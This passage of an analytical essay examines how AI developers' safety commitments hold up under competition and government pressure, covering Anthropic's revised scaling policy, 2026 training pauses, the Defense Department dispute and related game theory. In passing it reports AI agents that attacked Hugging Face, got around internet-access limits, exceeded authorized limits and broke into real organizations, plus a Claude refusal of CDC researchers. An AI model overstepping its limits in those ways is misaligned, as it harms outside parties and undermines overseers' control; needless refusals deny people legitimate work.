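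Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made the exception much more central. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For AI that can automate research, those recommendations would probably include security strong enough to resist most attacks by well-funded state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Many of its specific plans are in a public roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments".

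Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence the others. Anthropic also found that long lists of required safeguards for future models were too rigid, since nobody yet knows exactly which tests and protections those models will need.

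The company acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It weakened its pledge because of a prediction about its competitors, much as a legislator might drop a rule because of a prediction about China. Changing the policy before a crisis, when there was time to think, may have been wise. But the company gave up the pledge before anyone could see whether keeping it would have let a less careful competitor take over.

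Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many critics regard the change as a broken promise. Some conclude that no developer's safety commitments are worth much, and ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of objections to Anthropic's conduct from Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. The list includes the abandoned pledge.

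A pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and employees, customers and governments can rely on it only if the company keeps it then. Anthropic could answer that keeping a promise is irresponsible if it makes the world less safe, and that it announced the change openly. It also wrote in later versions of its policy that it might pause even when none of the listed situations applied, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause that it only said it might make.

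Other companies may copy the change, since companies that borrow each other's safeguards can also borrow the exceptions. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that some of its safety reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped inform its own criteria for which dangers to track.

In November 2026 Anthropic came close to a situation in which its promise to delay might apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's stock market prospectus, filed on November 10, in which Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. On November 9, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

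METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access to unpublished Anthropic data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's judgment of the newer model, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. That estimate doesn't settle the question, because faster research may not bring equally fast progress.

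Anthropic's "in the lead" promise would require it to delay only if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the promise may seldom apply.

### One careless release and three policies

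Suppose developers A, B and C each require safeguards of 80, on a scale from 0 to 100, before releasing a model that could help with cyberattacks. If a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, each company's policy allows it to lower its own requirement to that level.

1. C releases a model with safeguards of only 30, perhaps because it underestimated what the model could do. This breaks C's own policy.
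2. A cites C's release and lowers its requirement to 30.
3. B sees two competitors at 30 and does the same.
4. C cites A and B, and lowers its official requirement from 80 to 30.

C's mistake has become the standard for all three companies. Even if C later repairs its safeguards, A and B can still cite each other to justify keeping weaker ones. Any of the companies could raise its requirement voluntarily, but none of the policies would force it to.

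Each company might truthfully claim that its own decision added little risk. Once C's poorly protected model is available, criminals can use it, so better safeguards at A would stop few attacks. But after A and B have lowered their safeguards, fixing C's model no longer helps much, because criminals can switch to A's or B's.

The claim is weaker when models cause harm without a criminal's help, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. One company's accident does not prevent another's. If three companies each release a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27%, compared with 10% if only one company does.

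A limit on how far each company can lower its requirement changes the result:

| Limit in every policy | A's requirement | B's requirement | C's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stay 5 points above the least careful competitor | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Never go below 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The 5-point rule resembles OpenAI's promise to remain more protective. Under this rule, C cannot use A and B to excuse its release at 30, because it would have to be more careful than they are. But the rule provides little protection if C's release has no safeguards at all, because A and B could then go down to 5. A fixed minimum of 60 applies however careless C is, though A and B may lose customers to C while they comply.

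A duty to publish can also stop the chain if it applies early enough. Suppose A must publish its evidence about C a month before lowering its own requirement. C then has a month to repair its safeguards or show that A is wrong. If C does either, A loses its justification, B never sees a second careless competitor, and all three requirements stay at 80.

An announcement after the change could have the opposite effect, because B could cite it as proof that A had lowered its safeguards. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, but it does not promise advance notice. Its clause also has no rule for restoring the old requirement once the careless competitor improves.

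Clauses similar to Anthropic's promise to match its competitors can fail even if no company releases anything carelessly. If three companies each promise to adopt strict safeguards once the other two have, all three can keep their promises forever without any of them adopting the safeguards. To avoid this, one company has to go first, or all three have to agree on a date.

### Whether developers have used their clauses

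No developer appears to have announced that it was relaxing a safeguard under its competitor clause. OpenAI would have to acknowledge such a change publicly. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared, so a company that invoked such a clause could expect bad publicity.

The absence of announcements is only weak evidence that competition has not affected safety decisions, because a company can release a model a little earlier, or judge that it falls just short of a threshold, without mentioning a competitor. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's policy "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. A company with that much discretion may never need to invoke an exception based on what competitors do.

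A company can also rewrite the whole policy, as Anthropic did. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 it had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical ability. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but it does not seem to have published a new version of the framework since.

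OpenAI added safeguards for Astra, although its competitor clause would have permitted the opposite. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A company looking only for reasons to cut costs would probably not have accepted that.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training several times in 2026, although they were competing closely:

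| When | Company | What it held back | What led to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Wider release of Mythos | The model's unusual hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into real organizations during tests |
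| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got around limits on internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model, by at least six weeks | A decision to raise its security and alignment standards |

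Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training. The November delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

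Six weeks could matter in a close race, since it is almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor and nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. Amodei had earlier estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work.

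The pause probably delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller research projects, which could make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, so outsiders cannot verify the delay. However, the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but index funds were also due to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

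OpenAI probably lost some sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that exceeds its authorized limits is also a bad product. Customers might sue a company if its AI agent broke into someone else's computers while working for them. According to a headline in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17, about seven weeks after news of the decision.

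These cases don't fit easily with the simplest race model, in which a developer with a close and feared competitor can afford little caution. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back out of self-interest when racing is dangerous enough for them. Most of the pauses came after a company's own models had behaved dangerously or shown a dangerous ability, which made the risk to the company's business harder to ignore. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, by contrast, a higher risk of a setback did not make players noticeably more careful, perhaps because people respond more to an accident they have seen than to a risk given as a percentage.

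The two companies also paused at similar times in August, so neither necessarily fell far behind the other. But OpenAI could not count on a matching pause in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to halt training again. OpenAI still accepted the delay, and it acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

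The pauses show that restraint is possible despite competition, at least for a few weeks, but they can't show whether a company would delay for a year, or stop when its tests suggested danger but no accident had occurred. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to the second case, since Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted it, but Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the standard it had to meet.

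### A pause alone and a promise with conditions

The argument against pausing alone is strongest when the nearest competitor is less careful and would not slow down. The company that pauses loses customers and perhaps its best researchers, and the competitor releases the dangerous model anyway. Amodei (2026) uses this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as part of the case for staying near the front. Amodei argues that a successful and careful company leads others to copy its precautions, and that this works best when it is ahead.

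Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives recruitment as an example of how a leading company can influence its competitors. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This would be a real advantage of leading, but the evidence comes from Amodei, whose company benefits from the argument. He also admits that leading speeds up the whole field, which leaves less time to solve the problems that worry him.

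Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that brief delays can make AI safe enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that developers would need many years to reduce the risk to a very low level, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause and seek an international agreement, but would resume development if China remained determined to race. He therefore disagrees with Anthropic partly about when restraint should stop depending on what others do, and how hard to try for an agreement first.

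Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every competitor did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor will always refuse. This is a fair objection to a promise that takes effect only if every competitor cooperates. It applies less to a company that starts with strict safeguards and relaxes them only after publishing proof that a competitor has not adopted them.

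A company could combine the two approaches by maintaining some safeguards whatever its competitors do and adding stricter ones when they cooperate. Anthropic partly does this by promising to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It promises no comparable minimum for models that can automate AI research, where the choice is harder and where it most fears that a competitor will get ahead while it waits.

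## How a government can split competing developers

If developers will each keep a safeguard only while their competitors do, a large customer can pressure them by telling each one that the others are about to give way. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic that it had many other suppliers and gave the company three days to drop its usage limits. The rivals in this case were other American companies.

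### Divide and conquer

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) uses two standard games to analyze how an outsider can stop a group from cooperating when cooperation would harm the outsider. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, so each will try only if he trusts the other to join him. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the players need another reason to cooperate, such as the prospect of playing again.

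The outsider can block communication so the players cannot reassure each other. It can also bribe some of them to defect, or it can punish those who cooperate.

Splitting a group can benefit the public. The US Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, which makes every member afraid that another will confess first. Customers benefit when the cartel collapses. Posner and colleagues discuss when these methods make society better or worse off. A defense official might see suppliers who insist on the same usage limits as a kind of cartel, while someone who fears mass surveillance might be glad that they stick together.

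### Wedge strategies between states

Political scientists use the term wedge strategy for an attempt to prevent or break up a coalition by rewarding or threatening some of its members. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) concentrates on rewards, especially concessions a state makes to one potential enemy in order to isolate another. Such concessions can help a defensive state keep a lesser threat from joining a greater one, or an expansionist state keep its opponents from combining against it.

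Crawford compares two attempts from the 1930s to keep a country out of an opposing alliance. Britain tried to keep Italy away from Germany, partly by recognizing its conquest of Ethiopia, but Italy allied with Germany in May 1939. Three months later, Germany persuaded the Soviet Union to stay out of a coalition with Britain and France. Germany could offer the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, part of Poland and a free hand in most of the Baltic region. Britain and France could not match this because they had promised to defend Poland. A reward is more likely to work if the other side cannot make a better offer.

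Threats can push a coalition's members closer together, an example of the common-enemy effect. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa credits Crawford with the claim that rewards therefore split coalitions better than threats do, but he finds enough historical exceptions to doubt it as a general rule. In his theory, states usually prefer rewards but turn to threats when they feel they are in serious danger.

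A government can use the same methods on companies. The United States rewarded G42 with American technology for dropping its Chinese suppliers. A government that buys AI can offer contracts, and unlike an ordinary customer, it can also threaten to use its legal powers against a company.

### A contract worth 10 and a usage limit worth 4

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Several developers each have a contract worth 10 with a government department, and each values keeping a usage limit at 4. The department asks all of them to drop the limit.

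If all the developers refuse, the department gives in because it still needs AI from somebody, and each developer keeps both its contract and the limit. If at least one accepts, each developer that refuses loses its contract and incurs a penalty of 5.

| Developer's choice | If every other developer refuses | If at least one other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 + 4 = 14 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Accept | 10 | 10 |

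Let *q* be the chance that at least one other developer accepts. Refusing is then worth 14 × (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 14 − 15*q*. This exceeds 10 only if *q* is less than 4/15, so a developer accepts once it thinks there is more than about a 27% chance that another will.

The threshold is easier to reach when there are more developers. If there are four, refusing is the worse choice for any one of them when each of the other three has even a 10% chance of accepting, independently of the others.

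The department can win without paying more or punishing anyone, just by changing what each developer believes about the other. Suppose two developers would both refuse if they trusted each other, but an official hints to each that the other is wavering. If each then sees a 30% chance that the other will accept, refusing is worth 9.5 and accepting is worth 10, so both accept. They end up with 10 each instead of 14. They may never find out that the official was bluffing, because by then both have accepted.

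For other numbers, the threshold is the value of the limit divided by the sum of the contract and the penalty. A public pledge to refuse can raise the threshold if the developer would lose something by breaking it, such as customers or employees. A loss of 5 would reduce the value of accepting to 5, and the developer would then accept only if *q* is above 60%.

| Change to the example | Chance of another accepting at which a developer gives way |
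|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| No penalty for refusing | 40% |
| A penalty of 30 | 10% |
| Breaking a public pledge costs 5 | 60% |
| The limit is worth 16 to the developer | It never gives way |

Pledges can also change what developers believe about each other. If each developer's pledge convinces the rest that *q* is below 27%, they can all refuse even if there is no penalty for breaking a pledge, because each does best when they all refuse.

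The department can solve this cheaply by offering one developer an extra 5 for accepting. That developer then gets 15, which is more than the 14 it could get by refusing, so it accepts whatever the others do. The others know this and accept at the ordinary price. A single bribe of 5 therefore removes the limit from the whole industry, however many developers there are. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studies a general version of this method, in which a buyer ranks the people it wants to sign up and makes acceptance the best choice for each in turn.

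Developers would also find it harder to refuse in a real market than in this example, where a developer that accepts alone gets no extra business. If it took over a competitor's contract and earned 16, each developer would want to accept even when it was sure the others would refuse. The stag hunt would then become a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced pledge to refuse would do little to stop developers from accepting.

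Repeated dealings could still keep the developers united. A developer that broke ranks would gain 2 on the current contract, but if the others never trusted it again, it would get 10 instead of 14 on every later one. With these numbers, holding out pays if the developer cares about each contract at least a third as much as the one before it. But *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) shows that, in theory, repetition has only a limited ability to deter a leader who shares the gains with some of the group.

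### The demand, the deadline and the threats

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed account of how the relationship broke down. The terms of use for the military always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

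In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

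Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

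Judge Lin pointed out that these threats rest on opposite judgments, one that Anthropic endangers national security and the other that it is essential. They were still compatible as bargaining tactics, because each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. The remark about other vendors implied that *q* was close to 100%. That may have been true, since the department had already arranged to offer models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on its own AI platform. The remark was not necessarily an attempt to divide the developers.

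Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

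OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Sam Altman said it reflected the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to prevent uses that would violate those principles. In an internal memo, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI gave up little if the law already forbids everything that worries it, but if the law has gaps, as Amodei believes, the department may be able to use OpenAI's models in ways that Anthropic would have prohibited.

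Anthropic had refused even though it had good reason to expect that others would accept. In terms of the example, it valued its limits more than the contract and the penalty combined, or it expected a court to cancel most of the penalty. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, and the penalty was potentially much larger. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business.

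The department also seems to have wanted Anthropic as a supplier. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. A buyer has less power to split its suppliers when one of them makes something the others cannot.

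### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department argues that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. If a use of AI is wrong, Congress can prohibit it.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them "in real time" to ask for an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack might not have time for that call. If every supplier also had its own limits, a system built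 from several models would have to obey all of them.

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His position more closely resembled that of a manufacturer who will not sell a product for a job he thinks it cannot do safely. On surveillance he also had a democratic argument, since elected legislators who wrote the law before a practice was possible cannot be said to have approved that practice.

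The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another vendor. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch, and Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its vendors. The argument is a weaker reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the military from using Claude to write its advertising. Most of the legal dispute was over penalties like this, which went beyond losing the contract.

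### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. One applies to the Defense Department's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from federal contracts. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | Defense Department procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
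|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Does the risk have to involve malice? | Yes | No |
| Designation now | Set aside | In force |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand, which violates the Fifth. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. The department first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during military operations, but later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public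 example" of the company.

The appeals court asked whether Claude might fail the military, regardless of Anthropic's motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges considered it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a real operation could lead to deaths.

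Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Judge Lin's account. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, in what seems to be the same dispute over an operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The appeals court deferred more to officials because the subject was national security. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malice too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

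One valid designation is enough to keep Anthropic out of the department's supply chain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

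Also on November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company would not let the department use Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, though he may have been describing older terms that Anthropic had offered to drop.

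The penalty may also affect companies that never received it. Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that the designation could discourage other developers from setting safeguards and change how they negotiate. In the example, if a developer expected no penalty for refusing and then watched a competitor receive one, its threshold would fall from 40% to 27%. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the officials also cited competition with China, because the ruling could cause the government to lose access to advanced AI.

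### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was deciding whether to refuse, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter about the department's tactics. They wrote that officials were trying to split the companies by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they added, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

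Their analysis matches the example, except that knowing where the others stand helps only if they are going to refuse. If everyone knows that one developer will accept, the rest have even more reason to follow. TechRadar noted that Google and OpenAI were reportedly already negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

By the evening of February 26, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10. That is less than half a percent of the two companies' combined workforce, although the signers' influence would depend more on who they were than on how many signed. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits.

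The letter did not produce a joint refusal. OpenAI announced its agreement the day after those first signature counts. Employees cannot commit their company to what they ask for, so a competitor's executives had little reason to lower their estimate of *q*. The deadline also left almost no time for the letter to work.

The letter may have had smaller effects. Altman had a reason to present OpenAI's agreement as consistent with the limits his employees wanted, but he might have done so without the letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement, according to Fortune. Employees of both companies later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* describes another letter, sent in April, from more than 560 Google employees who wanted the company to refuse all classified military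 work. By then Google was reportedly close to an agreement that would let the department use its Gemini model. The second letter suggests that the first had not persuaded Google's leaders.

Crawford's argument suggests that threats would unite the companies, and to some extent they did. TechNet, CCIA and two other technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the department was offering contracts while it made threats, and a developer could support Anthropic in court and also replace it as a supplier.

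### Why the developers could not simply agree to refuse

The developers' surest defense in the example would be a contract in which each promised to refuse and to pay the others if it broke that promise. In the United States, such a contract might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who jointly refuse to sell except on certain terms may be breaking the law even if each could lawfully have refused alone.

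Competitors who jointly refuse to sell can break antitrust law even when the buyer is a government. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more, and the city soon raised their pay. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal. The lawyers had argued that better pay would improve the defense of the poor, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse for fixing prices.

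AI developers who jointly refused to drop a usage limit would not be fixing a price, so a court would probably look more closely at the effects of their agreement before condemning it, but they could still lose. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to decide whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might endanger patients. The Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because they had denied their customers something that competition might have provided. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court had also rejected the argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

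In their defense, the developers could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black residents seeking civil rights. But those residents were not competing to sell anything, whereas AI developers would be setting terms for their own business. Relying on this defense would be risky for any company. The Justice Department, which can bring antitrust cases, belongs to the same administration as the Defense Department. Private plaintiffs could also sue for the triple damages that American chipmakers feared before 1984.

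The law leaves the developers several other options:

- **Deciding alone.** Each can adopt a usage limit for its own reasons, publish it, and watch what the others do. Executives who privately promised each other to hold firm first would risk turning matching policies into evidence of an illegal agreement.
- **Petitioning together.** Competitors can generally lobby Congress or file a court brief jointly, as the trade groups did for Anthropic.
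- **Asking for permission.** A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement. The Defense Production Act also protects some industry agreements from antitrust claims, but only if the government sponsors them.

Public pledges that each company makes independently are therefore the most practical form of resistance. They can raise the threshold in the example, but one developer could still take the contract. If Congress prohibited the disputed uses, fully autonomous killing and warrantless AI surveillance of Americans, no developer could win business by allowing them, and elected officials would have made the decision, as the department says they should.

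## When rivals cooperate against a shared danger

American developers would take a legal risk if they promised one another to keep a usage limit, but rivals who fear the same thing sometimes cooperate without a promise. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews research on how people or groups cooperate more because they face a common enemy, which can be a person, a group or nature itself. If dangerous AI had this effect, companies and governments would have a reason to keep safety rules that their fear of each other tempts them to drop.

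### How a greater danger can help or hinder

Some theories in De Jaegher's review explain the effect by how much each party's effort matters. A threat can make every contribution critical, so that no party can safely leave the work to others. Whether it does depends on the kind of danger. Suppose, for example, that two companies can each spend 3 on a safeguard, and that a disaster would cost each of them 10. Let *q* be the chance that the other company spends.

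- If the disaster is avoided only when both companies have the safeguard, spending 3 saves a company 10 with probability *q*. It pays when *q* is above 30%.
- If one company's safeguard protects both, spending makes a difference only when the other company does not spend. It pays when *q* is below 70%.
- If both safeguards are necessary, but a company can instead buy complete protection for itself at a price of 5, joining in costs 3 + 10 × (1 − *q*) on average. That is less than 5 only when *q* is above 80%.

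The answers change if the disaster would cost each company 30:

| Situation | Spending pays if the disaster costs 10 and *q* is | Spending pays if the disaster costs 30 and *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards are necessary | above 30% | above 10% |
| One safeguard is enough | below 70% | below 90% |
| Both are necessary, but private protection costs 5 | above 80% | above 93% |

In the first row, a greater danger makes cooperation easier, which is the common-enemy effect. In the second row, a company that is sure the other will act leaves the work to it, however great the danger. Adding more companies makes this worse. If every company is equally likely to act and a disaster means a loss of 10, the chance that nobody acts is 9% with two companies and 26% with ten.

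In the third row, a greater danger makes cooperation harder. A company that cooperates when no others do now loses 30 instead of 10, while one that chooses private protection still loses 5. For a government, private protection might be a large lead over its rival. An official who believes that winning the race would keep his country safe may respond to a more frightening account of AI by racing harder.

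Unlike a flood or an epidemic, AI agents can also choose their targets. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) models an intelligent attacker that can see which players have not defended themselves. Such an attacker makes joint defense more or less likely, depending on the model's parameters. If rogue agents looked for the least protected network, every company would want to avoid being the weakest, but it could do that by buying better security, without slowing down.

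### Boys at a summer camp and students with 40 euros

The best-known experiment on shared problems took place at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys, aged about 11, into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films did not help, and the boys threw food at each other.

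The researchers then staged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a failure of the camp's water supply and a truck that would not start. After several of these, Eagles made up about 36% of the Rattlers' friendship choices, up from about 6%, and Rattlers made up about 23% of the Eagles' choices, up from about 8%. The sample was tiny, and the adults controlled both the quarrel and its solution. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that many later studies also found that hostile groups begin to like each other when they face a common enemy.

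In a 1949 camp study, Sherif reconciled two groups by having them play together against an outside team. He avoided this method in his later Oklahoma study because it unites some groups by widening their conflict with others.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) measured how much people would pay to avoid a shared loss. They put 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If a group collected €120, its members kept the money they had left. If it did not, they all lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the experiment.

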